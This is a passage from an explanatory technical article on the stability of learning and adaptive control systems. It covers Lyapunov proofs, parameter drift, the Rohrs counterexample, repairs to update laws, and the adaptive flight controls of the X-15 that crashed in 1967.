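# Stability of machine-learning controllers while they are learning

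## What it means for a learning controller to be stable

A controller is a device or program that takes measurements from a physical system and computes an input to steer it. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the software that keeps a two-legged robot upright. Engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant and controller form a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the plant's state, sensors measure the new state, and the controller uses that measurement to compute its next output. Returning measurements to the controller in this way is called feedback. Feedback lets a simple controller correct errors that nobody foresaw, but too large a correction can cause a larger error, which leads to a still larger correction. A loop in which errors keep growing like this is unstable, and such instability can destroy an aircraft.

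Engineers have good tools for proving that a controller with fixed parameters is stable, at least when the plant is simple. A learning controller changes its parameters in response to data. These parameters may be a few gains (the numbers by which the controller multiplies its measurements) or thousands of weights in a neural network. If they change during operation, a stability proof for the old parameters may not cover the new ones or the transition between them. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, gave an early statement of the desired guarantee, that the loop is stable whatever sequence of weights the algorithm learns.

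### Stability of a fixed loop

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describe the plant at time step t, such as an angle and a speed. With a fixed controller the whole loop reduces to one rule, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). An equilibrium is a state that this rule maps to itself, and a shift of coordinates puts it at zero. With ‖x‖ for the size of the state, the standard definitions are these:

- The equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if the state stays as close as anyone asks, provided it starts close enough: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(t)‖ < ε for all t.
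- It is asymptotically stable if small deviations also die out: x(t) → 0 whenever ‖x(0)‖ is small enough.
- It is exponentially stable if they die out at some guaranteed rate: ‖x(t)‖ ≤ c·e^(−λt)·‖x(0)‖ for positive constants c and λ.
- Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to it: all x(0) for which x(t) → 0.
- A system with input w and output y has finite gain if some constant η satisfies sup ‖y(t)‖ ≤ η · sup ‖w(t)‖, where sup is, roughly, the largest value over the whole run.

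Most of these properties are local. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, defines stable and asymptotically stable equilibria in essentially this way and notes that, unless it states otherwise, these properties hold only in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. A claim that a controller is stable therefore means little without the size of that neighbourhood.

In a linear loop, f multiplies the state by a fixed matrix D, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of D has magnitude below 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a state that it maps to a multiple of itself.) An asymptotically stable linear loop is also exponentially stable, and its region of attraction is the whole space. A nonlinear loop can be asymptotically stable without being exponentially stable. Under x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)³, for example, a small deviation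 shrinks to zero, but only about as fast as 1/√(2t), which is slower than any exponential.

The usual method for proving that a nonlinear loop is stable comes from an 1892 thesis by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Solving for the trajectories is rarely feasible, so one instead looks for a Lyapunov function V, similar to an energy, that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and shows that V decreases at every step: V(x(t+1)) < V(x(t)) whenever x(t) is not zero.

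The plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ + u(t) has one state, x, and u is the controller's output. With u = 0, any nonzero state moves away from zero. The controller u = −x gives the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t)(1 + x(t)²). Each step multiplies the function V(x) = x² by ((1 + x²)/2)², which is below 1 exactly when x lies between −1 and 1. From any nonzero start in that interval, V therefore falls at every step, so the state stays in the interval and converges to zero. This makes zero asymptotically stable, with the interval as its region of attraction. In five steps, a start at 0.9 shrinks to about 0.17, while a start at 1.1 grows to about 330.

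Finding V is the hard part. Kretchmar remarks that no step-by-step method generates Lyapunov functions. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) makes the same point about 25 years later and reviews attempts to learn such functions. The paper also bases the region of attraction on the set of states where a proof holds, which can be smaller than the set that would actually return to equilibrium.

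Finite gain describes a system by how its output responds to inputs such as gusts, sensor noise or commands. For linear systems with fixed parameters, it is equivalent to asymptotic stability if inputs can reach every state and outputs reveal every state. It also shows why the loop has to be studied as a whole, since components that each have finite gain can form an unstable loop. In Kretchmar's illustration, two components with gains of 2 and 5 are connected in a ring, and a signal can grow tenfold on every pass.

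### Three claims about a controller that changes

Learning adds a second update rule, for the controller's parameters θ(t). The state follows x(t+1) = F(x(t), θ(t)) while the parameters follow something like θ(t+1) = G(θ(t), x(t)). People who call such a controller stable may mean quite different things.

Frozen stability means that if learning stopped at any moment, the loop would be asymptotically stable with the current θ held fixed. This is the property that standard methods can test. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005) that engineers must freeze the learning in NASA's adaptive flight controls before they can use the classical linear tests. Kretchmar calls stability with constant weights static stability, and observes that the leading work on neural controllers in the 1990s, by Suykens, De Moor and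 their group, guaranteed only this during training. Each weight setting their algorithm passed through gave a stable loop when held fixed, but the algorithm did not guarantee stability while the weights were changing.

A controller is stable during learning if, with the two rules running together, the state stays bounded and settles while θ changes. Kretchmar calls this dynamic stability.

Learner convergence means that the parameters θ settle to fixed values, regardless of how the plant behaves. Those values could destabilize the plant, or they could be excellent but arrive too late to prevent a crash. Good control does not guarantee convergence either. Jacklin and colleagues describe a learner that estimates how an aircraft responds to its controls. Once control is good, the inputs hardly vary, so sensor noise dominates the data and the estimate drifts towards zero. Engineers respond by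 switching the learning off at intervals or by adding deliberate disturbances to the commands, but both remedies are hard to verify. A learner may also have only a few seconds to save a damaged aircraft, and the larger update steps that make learning faster tend to make it unstable.

Published requirements differ in which of these properties they include. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), a NASA memorandum, gives eight safety requirements for an automatic gearbox trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards. Two concern the learning process, requiring that convergence be guaranteed and that its rate be bounded. The other six restrict gear changes and engine speed. None of the eight requires a stable loop at every stage of learning, which Kretchmar had called for seventeen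 years earlier. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists both stability and convergence, for the adaptive algorithm and for the closed loop, during development and in operation.

The NASA memorandum also relies on the inference that if a specification holds at the start, and every later change passes its own check, the specification still holds after any number of changes. This is sound for a rule such as "never shift down in first gear", because the rule concerns one action at a time, but it is false for stability, which concerns the whole run.

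### Two stable controllers, one unstable loop

A linear plant with two states is enough to show this. Each state halves at every step unless the controller intervenes, so x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), where x and u are both pairs of numbers. One feedback gain adds twice the second state to the first, giving the closed-loop matrix P = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]]. The other adds twice the first state to the second, giving Q = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so either controller, left in place, brings every starting state back to zero. Under P alone, for instance, if the plant starts at (0, 1), the first state is 2, 2, 1.5 and 1 over the first four steps, and about 0.04 by the tenth.

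If a learner alternates between P and Q, starting with Q, the state (1, 0) goes to (0.5, 2), then (4.25, 1), then (2.125, 9), then roughly (19.1, 4.5). After twenty steps it is more than three million times its original size. Each pair of steps multiplies the state by PQ = [[4.25, 1], [1, 0.25]], whose larger eigenvalue is (4.5 + √20)/2, or about 4.49.

Eigenvalues describe the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly, but not the temporary growth before then. Here, either matrix can stretch a state by a factor of about 2.12 in a single step if the state lies in that matrix's worst direction. The state soon turns out of that direction if the matrix stays the same. But if the loop switches matrices after that step, the state lies in the other matrix's worst direction and is stretched by about 2.12 again, so it grows by a factor of about 4.49 over the two steps.

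In Lyapunov's terms, P has a function V that falls at every step and Q has another, but no single function falls under both. If one did, any order of switching would be safe. (This is why the example needs two states. In a linear loop with one state, V = x² falls under every stabilizing gain.)

With a nonlinear plant, a learning controller can fail in a second way, after only one switch. In the earlier plant with the cubic term, suppose the learner chooses k in u = −kx. The region of attraction extends to √3, about 1.73, when k = 2, but only to 1 when k = 1. If the learner moves from k = 2 to k = 1 while the state is at 1.2, the next state is about 1.46 and the state keeps growing, even though both controllers are asymptotically stable.

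The converse also fails. A learning loop can stay bounded and settle even if its early controllers would be unstable when frozen, because the learner replaces them in time.

Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning* (2004), use a more extreme pair of matrices, with eigenvalues of 0.9 and an off-diagonal entry of 10, for which the state grows more than a hundredfold every two steps. They also cite a result showing that whether the state stays bounded can be undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers the question correctly in every case. This holds even if the learning algorithm only switches between two sets of gains and the plant is disturbed only once, at the start. We therefore can't expect to find a general test for stability during learning.

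Restricting the changes can keep the system stable. Control engineers have long known that switching among stable gains is safe if it is slow enough, because the temporary growth under each controller then has time to die away. Ng and Kim use this fact in a monitor between the learner and the plant. When the learner proposes a new gain, the monitor multiplies the closed-loop matrices of the last N steps, including the new one. It repeats the calculation with the new matrix filling more and more of the window, and accepts the gain only if every product shrinks every state by a set margin. With this filter, the state stays bounded under any bounded disturbance, whatever the learning algorithm. In their simulation, with a window of 150 steps, the monitor let the harsh pair switch only about once in 140 steps, and the state stayed small. The engineer must know the plant's matrices, and the plant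 must be linear. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) applies the same principle to neural controllers. Each controller would be stable if it were never replaced, and an update is allowed only when a further condition holds.

### Learning in simulation and learning on the plant

How much stability during learning matters depends on where the learning takes place. Wilkinson and colleagues reserve the word training for learning in a controlled setting, outside operation. If a controller trains in a simulator and its parameters never change again, an unstable trial only wastes some computing time, and it is enough to prove frozen stability of the final controller. That controller must still be stable on the real plant, though, and the simulator may omit dynamics that determine whether it is, such as delay in an actuator or bending in a wing.

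Trials on the real plant are dangerous. Kretchmar suggests that reinforcement learning applied directly to a helicopter rotor might crash thousands or tens of thousands of helicopters before it found a stable controller. Learning also makes verification harder. As van Wesel and Goodloe point out, a learner that keeps changing invalidates earlier verification, so it has to be checked during operation. Testing doesn't avoid this problem. Ng and Kim calculate that a convincing demonstration that 100 aircraft can fly safely for 10,000 hours each would take a million hours of test flights.

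For some plants, there is little alternative to learning during operation. Nobody can simulate in advance every way an aircraft might be damaged, and adaptive flight control exists largely to handle the cases that were not simulated. Methods that learn on an unknown plant often provide a weaker stability guarantee. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) treats stability during learning and stability afterwards as separate questions. It guarantees that, after a period of exploration, the state stays bounded in the mean-square sense with a probability that approaches 1 as learning continues. Before that, the method may try unstable control laws, so the paper recommends having a separately designed safe controller take over whenever the state leaves a region fixed in advance.

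## Adjusting one unknown gain: a proof of stability and how it breaks

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation. Its practitioners met the problem of stability during learning in the 1950s, when they wanted autopilots for aircraft whose behaviour changes greatly with speed and altitude. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, credit Whitaker and colleagues with an early update law that became known as the MIT rule. A reference model, which is a small simulation of how the aircraft ought to respond to commands, runs alongside the plant. The rule adjusts a controller parameter θ to reduce the error e between the plant's output and the model's:

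dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here γ is a positive rate, and the rule is gradient descent on the squared error. Engineers call the whole arrangement model reference adaptive control.

The MIT rule came without a stability proof, and it can destabilize the loop, especially if the adjustment lags well behind the error. In their lecture *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström call the early years of flight tests without analysis "the brave period". In the mid-1960s, Shackcloth, Butchart, Parks and others started from the proof, writing one Lyapunov function for the plant and the parameter together and then choosing an update law that keeps this function from rising. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that the MIT rule looks, in hindsight, like a partial version of this idea, since its cost function includes only the performance error.

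### Deriving the law from the proof

Consider a plant with one state, dx/dt = ax + u, whose constant a the designer does not know. Time now runs continuously, in seconds, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The controller is u = −kx, which makes the closed loop dx/dt = (a − k)x. With k frozen, this loop is asymptotically stable exactly when k is greater than a. Since the designer can't pick such a k in advance, the controller searches for one with the law

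dk/dt = g·x²

where g is a positive adaptation rate. The gain rises for as long as the state is away from zero. In the terms of model reference control, the reference here is a state that stays at zero. The law assumes that the designer knows the sign of the control effect, in this case that a positive u pushes x upwards.

The Lyapunov function covers both the state and the gain:

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g)

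The second term measures how far k is from a + 1, a gain that would give the pleasant frozen loop dx/dt = −x. Differentiating V gives

dV/dt = x·(a − k)x + (k − a − 1)·(1/g)·dk/dt

and substituting g·x² for dk/dt turns the right-hand side into x²(a − k + k − a − 1), which is −x². The unknown a has cancelled, and the update law has the form it has in order to make this happen. V itself contains a, so nobody could compute it in flight, but only the proof needs V. The controller needs only x.

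V never rises, so x and k both stay bounded. The integral of x² over the whole run can't exceed V(0), and since x can't change arbitrarily fast, x must go to zero. The gain only rises and is bounded, so it converges. The loop is therefore stable during learning, from every starting state and for every value of a.

The proof does not determine the final value of k. Because dV/dt = −x² does not depend on k, V stays constant once x is zero, whatever the gain. The plant and learner together have a line of equilibria, one for each value of k, and at some of these values the plant would be unstable if k were held fixed. Most of the problems described in this section come from this line of equilibria.

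### What happens during the transient

Take a = 1, g = 1, x(0) = 1 and k(0) = 0. Dividing the rate of change of x² by the rate of change of k gives d(x²)/dk = 2(1 − k), and hence

x² = 1 + 2k − k²

The state x grows at first, peaking at √2 (about 1.41) when k passes 1, roughly 0.62 seconds into the run. Until then, freezing k would leave the system unstable, so if an operator switched off the learning after half a second, x would grow without bound. After the peak, x falls to zero while k approaches 1 + √2, about 2.41.

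This final gain depends on the initial state, and it does not estimate either the plant's constant, which is 1, or the gain in the Lyapunov function, which is 2. From x(0) = 3, the same controller on the same plant would end at k = 4.16. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe the method as an exhaustive search through the space of gains until something works, with the downside that the transient may be poor.

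For k(0) = 0 and positive a, the state peaks at √(x(0)² + a²/g). With g = 0.01 it peaks at about 10 after some three seconds, and if a were 5 it would peak at about 50. The stability proof holds in all these cases, since it guarantees only that the peak is finite. If an aircraft can survive a deviation of at most 5, its designer needs a bound on the peak, which this formula can't give without a bound on a. Faster learning, with g = 100, lowers the peak to 1.005, but k ends at about 11, far more gain than the plant needs.

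### A small disturbance and a slow actuator

Suppose now that a constant disturbance of 0.5 acts on the plant, so that dx/dt = (1 − k)x + 0.5, with g = 1 again. No finite gain holds x exactly at zero. When k is large and changes slowly, x sits close to 0.5/(k − 1), which makes dk/dt about 0.25/(k − 1)². Integrating this gives

k ≈ 1 + (0.75t)^(1/3)

The gain grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of time, which is called parameter drift. The proof fails because the disturbance makes the derivative of the Lyapunov function dV/dt = −x² + 0.5x, which is positive whenever x is between 0 and 0.5. While x stays in that range, V can keep rising indefinitely.

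In the ideal plant the drift does no harm, and the state even shrinks as k grows. But a real actuator takes time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two lags, each a stage whose output approaches its input exponentially with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The frozen loop then has the characteristic polynomial 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1), and the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard algebraic check, shows that the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. Above 16.2, the delayed corrections are so strong that each one overshoots by more than the last.

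The drifting gain reaches 16.2 after about 4,700 seconds, or 78 minutes. By then x has fallen to about 0.033, so the controller fails just after its best performance of the run. Oscillations then grow, the larger x² drives k up faster, and the law cannot reduce k. A disturbance a tenth as large would only postpone the failure, to about five and a half days. In either case, an hour-long test flight would end before the failure appeared.

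Lags can also make the adaptive law fail without any disturbance, if the first transient is large enough. Even by the lag-free formula, starting at x = 15.2 raises k to the limit. Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, analysed nearly the same problem. Their plant had a = 4 and a neglected lag with a time constant of 0.05, so with the gain held fixed, the loop was stable only for gains between 4 and 16. Starting with a gain of 3, an output of 1 and an adaptation rate of 5, the controller brought the output to zero. The output diverged when they raised its starting value to 2.4, lengthened the lag to 0.07 or raised the adaptation rate to 30. Their theorem replaces global stability with a region of attraction, which expands to the whole space as the lag goes to zero and shrinks as the adaptation rate rises.

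### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved global stability for large families of adaptive laws. The proofs assumed the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of integrations between its input and output. Knowing this, the designer could ensure that a crucial part of the loop never delayed a sinusoid by more than 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle. Real plants break this condition at high frequencies, where small lags add up.

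Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens then, and published a revised account in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). In the notation of transfer functions, where s stands for differentiation, their plant was

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

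The designer knows about the first factor only. The second is a fast, well-damped pair of modes that the design model leaves out. The reference model was 3/(s + 3), and the controller was u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y the measured output. If the second factor were absent, gains of k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would match the reference model exactly. The simulations began at 1.14 and −0.65, which gave a stable loop. The plant is also stable with no controller, so any instability has to come from the adaptation. The 1985 paper reports these runs:

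| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles for a long time, then unstable |

The adaptive part of the controller multiplies the error by a measured signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the signal again. If the error and the signal contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product generally has a non-zero average, so its integral grows in proportion to time and the adaptive part does not have finite gain. At 16.1 radians per second the plant delays a sinusoid by 180 degrees, so a correction at that frequency reinforces the error, and the growing gain soon makes the loop unstable. In the first run this happened while the parameters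 were still well inside the range where the linearized loop was stable, so testing that loop with the parameters frozen would not have revealed the instability.

The second mechanism is the same drift as in the one-gain example, and it operates at any frequency. In the last run the command is zero, so the error equals the output and −k_y rises at the rate y², which is the law dk/dt = g·x² with g = 1. The stability limit with the gains frozen is k_y ≈ −17 by the Routh–Hurwitz test, and k_y should cross it after about 800 seconds by the cube-root argument. Rohrs and colleagues found that a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t was enough to make a plant with less damping in the neglected modes go unstable in about the same time as in the fourth run.

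The 1982 paper also reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. The 1985 version omits those runs and gives a rule that the time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance. By that rule, a disturbance of a few millionths would take billions of times as long to cause instability as one of 0.5, so the runs with larger disturbances are the better evidence. The 1985 version also softens the 1982 conclusion that the existing laws could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. It accepts them as such if a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" is ready to take over.

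### Replies, and the need for excitation

Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations in the 1985 paper by Rohrs and colleagues but explained them differently in a commentary published directly after it. He argued that the controller had to learn two parameters from data that could determine only one.

In the example, with a constant command, the output settles at the right value whenever the parameters lie on the line k_r = 0.5 − k_y. Both (k_r, k_y) = (1.5, −1) and (10.5, −10) are on it. Constant data fit both pairs equally well, so even a tiny disturbance can push the parameters along the line until they reach its unstable part.

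The remedy is persistent excitation. A vector of signals w(t) is persistently exciting if it varies enough in every direction during every time window of some fixed length. Formally, there are positive constants T and α such that the integral of w·wᵀ from t to t + T is at least αI for all t, where I is the identity matrix. A constant command excites one direction, and one sinusoid excites two. With enough excitation, the line of equilibria shrinks to a point, and an ideal adaptive loop becomes exponentially stable in the state and the parameters together. The loop can then tolerate some disturbance and unmodelled dynamics.

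Rohrs and colleagues replied that the margin gained in this way may be extremely small, and that the sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second that destroyed their loop was itself sufficiently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to be strong at low frequencies, where the design model is accurate. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) made this more precise. Parameters can drift even with persistently exciting signals and an arbitrarily small adaptation rate if too much of the signals' energy lies at frequencies where the relevant transfer function has a negative real part. Åström too had asked for a sinusoid that was low enough in frequency and large enough in amplitude, so by 1985 the two sides were close to agreement. Rohrs, Stein and Åström wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) together.

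In practice, an operator may not want an aircraft to wobble so that its autopilot can learn. Åström summed up his policy as "don't fit a model to bad data". He suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation. Jacklin and colleagues later found both measures hard to verify. Excitation also cannot help the one-gain law above, whose gain k never falls. An unmodelled probing signal would act as another disturbance and make k rise faster.

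### Bursting

In some loops, drift leads to a repeating cycle called bursting instead of lasting failure. The parameters drift into an unstable region, the output swings widely for a short time, and the swings supply enough information to bring the parameters back. The output then settles, and the drift starts again.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a minimal example in discrete time. The plant is y(t+1) = 1.5y(t) + b + u(t), and the learner's model of it leaves out the offset b. The controller is u = −θ̂y + 1, where θ̂ is the current estimate of 1.5 and the target for y is 1. At equilibrium, y equals its target, but θ̂ settles at 1.5 + b because the model can account for the offset only through θ̂. If θ̂ is then held fixed, each step multiplies a deviation of y from its target by −b, so the loop is stable for any b between 0 and 1.

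The learning loop has a stricter limit. With both of the estimator's constants at 0.1, the loop's equilibrium is stable for positive b only up to about 0.955. At b = 0.98, the frozen controller is therefore stable but the learning loop is not. Small deviations in the learning loop alternate in sign and grow by about 2.6 per cent per step. Once they are large, the offset matters little compared with the true dynamics, so the estimate falls back towards 1.5, where the loop damps deviations strongly. The estimate then begins to rise slowly again. Anyone who inspected the controller while the deviations were small would see accurate output.

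Sensor noise can also cause bursts by entering the update law and making the controller's gains fluctuate. The state then obeys an equation with random coefficients. Åström analyses the simplest such equation, dx = (−dt + dw₁)x + dw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are random walks. The state decays on average, but its distribution has fat tails, and if the variance rate of w₁ exceeds 2, the variance of the state grows to infinity. A guarantee about the average state would therefore not rule out large excursions.

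### Four repairs

In the 1980s, control engineers developed several modifications to the update law. The table shows four of them applied to the running example, with a = 1, g = 1, x(0) = 1, k(0) = 0 and no actuator lags.

| Update law | With a constant disturbance of 0.5 | With no disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Original: dk/dt = x² | k grows without limit | x goes to 0, k to 2.41 |
| Dead zone: dk/dt = x² while x is outside ±0.1, otherwise 0 | k stops near 6, x near 0.1 | x goes to 0, k stops near 2.41 |
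| Leakage: dk/dt = x² − 0.01k | k settles near 3.6, x near 0.19 | x settles at 0.1, k at 1 |
| Projection: dk/dt = x² while k is below 10, otherwise 0 | k stops at 10, x near 0.056 | x goes to 0, k to 2.41 |
| Normalization: dk/dt = x²/(1 + x²) | k grows without limit | x goes to 0, k to 2.30 |

A dead zone stops the learning when the error is small enough that a disturbance could have caused it. The designer gives up accuracy inside the zone and has to choose its width. Without lags, any width stops the drift in this example. With the two lags, a zone narrower than about ±0.033 would let k pass 16.2 before the learning stopped, so the right width depends on the size of the disturbance and on dynamics that the model leaves out. For more general plants, *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (Karafyllis and Krstic, 2025) describes the robustness of a dead zone alone as only local, meaning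 it holds for limited disturbances and starting states.

Leakage, also called sigma-modification, steadily pulls the parameter back towards zero. Of the modifications to the update law that Karafyllis and Krstic compare, it is the only one that needs no known bound on the unknown parameter. Its drawback is that, even when nothing is wrong, it removes gain that the plant in the example needs, so the state can no longer settle at zero. Ioannou and Kokotovic, who proposed such a law for their plant with neglected lags, found that the leftover error grows with the square root of the leakage rate, which agrees with the 0.1 in the table.

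The loop approaches that value less smoothly than the table suggests. After the first transient, the state becomes very small while k leaks away from about 2.4. The gain falls below 1 after a minute and a half, and for the next two minutes the frozen controller is unstable, though the state is still too small for the instability to be noticeable. Then x jumps to about 0.7 and the gain recovers. Smaller bursts follow until the loop settles. All this happens without a disturbance, so leakage has replaced unlimited drift with bounded bursts.

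Leakage also does not protect against every combination of lag and command. In simulations by Ioannou and Kokotovic with a lag of 0.05 and a command of 3 sin 10t, the error grew without bound at leakage rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.06, but stayed bounded at 0.08. With a longer lag of 0.08 and a gentler command, no leakage rate kept the error bounded. Leakage is still the routine choice. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) says that all update laws drift under disturbances and names leakage as the standard cure. *Vector-Field-Guided Constraint-Following Control for Geometric Path Following of Uncertain Mechanical Systems* (2026) uses a leakage law and proves that the path and parameter errors end up within a bound, which is a weaker result than convergence to zero.

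Projection keeps the parameter within fixed limits so that it cannot drift past them, but the designer has to know where to put those limits. In the example with lags, the upper limit must be less than 16.2 but greater than the unknown a, or the law may never reach a stabilizing gain. If the designer knows enough to choose such a limit, projection is the most direct of the four repairs, and it does not change the disturbance-free behaviour as long as k stays below the limit. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that a smooth form of projection makes adaptive control of linear plants robust to unmodelled dynamics from any starting state of the plant, provided that the controller can measure every state.

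Normalization divides the update by the size of the signals, which limits how fast the parameter can move. This helps with violent transients but not with slow drift, because the divisor is close to 1 when x is small. From x(0) = 15.2, where the original law drove k to 16.2, the normalized law ends at about k = 3.5 if the lags are ignored. However, normalization slows the response when speed matters most, so the peak of the state rises from 15.2 to about 25, and from the usual start at 1 it rises from 1.41 to 2.1. Designers therefore tend to combine normalization with one of the other repairs.

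### Newer laws that do not drift

Since 2024, two lines of work have tried to remove the drift with fewer drawbacks. In *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence*, Wang, Baldi and van Waarde (2026) base the update on recorded measurements, to which the controller adds a finite number of new samples during operation. After the last sample, the data stay fixed and the gains approach a limit exponentially, whatever the current noise. The recorded data must be rich enough, but the signals need not stay exciting afterwards. If the plant changes after the last sample, the controller does not adapt to the change.

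Wang and colleagues also distinguish the learner's convergence from stability more carefully than most. Noise in the stored data makes the gains converge to values other than the ideal ones, and the resulting controller may be unstable. They therefore derive a necessary and sufficient condition on the signal-to-noise ratio for guaranteeing that the final loop is stable.

The other line of work is deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, or DADS. In the 2025 version by Karafyllis and Krstic, the controller learns a single number z and uses exp(z) as a gain. The update law is dz/dt = Γ·exp(−z)·(V − ε)⁺, where Γ is a rate, V is a Lyapunov function of the plant's state, ε is a tolerance chosen by the designer, and the superscript + sets negative values to zero. The gain exp(z) therefore grows at the rate Γ(V − ε) while V exceeds ε, and otherwise stays constant. This is the running example's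 law with a dead zone. They also add nonlinear damping, a control action that strengthens steeply as the state moves away from zero.

The theorem guarantees that V ends up no larger than ε and that the gain converges, for disturbances and unknown parameters of any bounded size. The designer does not need to know the bounds in advance, only the signs of the coefficients that multiply the control inputs. The plant must satisfy a matching condition, which means that the control inputs could cancel the disturbances and unknown terms directly if the controller knew them. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (Karafyllis, Krstic and Aslanidis, 2024) had already extended the approach to a class of plants in which disturbances enter at earlier stages than the control does. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback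 Systems* (2026) extends it to controllers that measure only part of the state.

These guarantees cover disturbances and unknown parameters within a given model structure, but not an actuator lag outside it. The final gain in a DADS loop is finite, but its bound depends on quantities the designer does not know. In the 2026 paper, the estimate behind that bound contains the size of the unknown parameters raised to the eighth power. A plant with lags has an upper limit on its gain, such as the 16.2 in the example, and the theorem does not guarantee that the final gain stays below that limit.

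*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) represents unmodelled dynamics as an extra term whose size is at most δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where Y and U collect the plant's outputs and inputs. It guarantees stability when δ is below a threshold that depends on the model. If the model is a neural network, making it larger may reduce δ, since a larger network fits the plant better, but it can also lower the threshold.

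## The X-15 crash of 1967 and its self-adjusting flight controls

In 1961, NASA and the US Air Force began flying the MH-96, an adaptive controller with no proof of stability. No one had yet derived an adaptive law from such a proof. Honeywell built the MH-96 for the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew above 350,000 feet and faster than six times the speed of sound. Only the third of the three X-15s carried it. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up during its 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight controls.

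### How the MH-96 chose its gain

An aircraft's control surfaces work by pushing against the air, so a deflection that barely turns the X-15 at high altitude can turn it violently lower down. A fixed gain is therefore too weak in thin air or too strong in dense air. The MH-96, the X-15's self-adjusting flight control system, changed the gain without measuring the air.

In pitch and roll, the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The reference model's rate approached the commanded rate with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the measured rate by a gain K, and a servo passed the result to the hydraulic actuators that moved the tail surfaces. Raising K makes the aircraft follow the model more closely, but at a value called the critical gain, lags in the servo and actuators make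 the loop start to oscillate.

The adaptive part was a device called the gain changer. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by Thompson and Welsh, describes how it worked. A filter passed only oscillations near the natural frequency of the servo and actuator loop. A rectifier turned the filtered signal into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation, and the gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference. It raised the gain, K, while the voltage was below the reference and lowered it while the voltage was above.

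Let L be the effectiveness of the control surfaces, meaning how strongly the aircraft rotates for each degree of deflection. The loop starts to oscillate when K·L reaches a constant c, which depends mainly on the servo and actuators. If the gain changer holds the loop at that point, K equals c/L. K·L governs the aircraft's response, so the response is then uniform across all speeds and altitudes. The designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to achieve this, but the loop was always close to instability, and if L rose quickly, K had to fall just as quickly.

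### Limit cycles and rate limits

The small oscillation that the gain changer was designed to detect is a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a particular size and frequency. If the limit cycle is stable, nearby motions converge to it. Linear loops cannot have limit cycles because their oscillations die out, grow forever or, exactly at the boundary between decay and growth, keep whatever size they started with. In a nonlinear loop, an oscillation can grow until the nonlinearity limits its size.

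In the X-15, the limited speed of the actuators could sustain a large limit cycle. The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. When the controller commands faster movement, the surface travels at full speed in one direction until it meets the returning command, then reverses, tracing a sawtooth over time. Engineers call this rate saturation. If an otherwise perfect actuator with this limit receives a command that swings between −20 and +20 degrees about every 1.5 seconds, the surface moves only about ±10 degrees and lags the command by a sixth of a cycle, or a quarter of a second. A larger command at the same frequency produces no more movement, and the lag approaches a quarter of a cycle. The extra lag can make the loop unstable, while the cap on the surface's movement keeps the oscillation from growing indefinitely.

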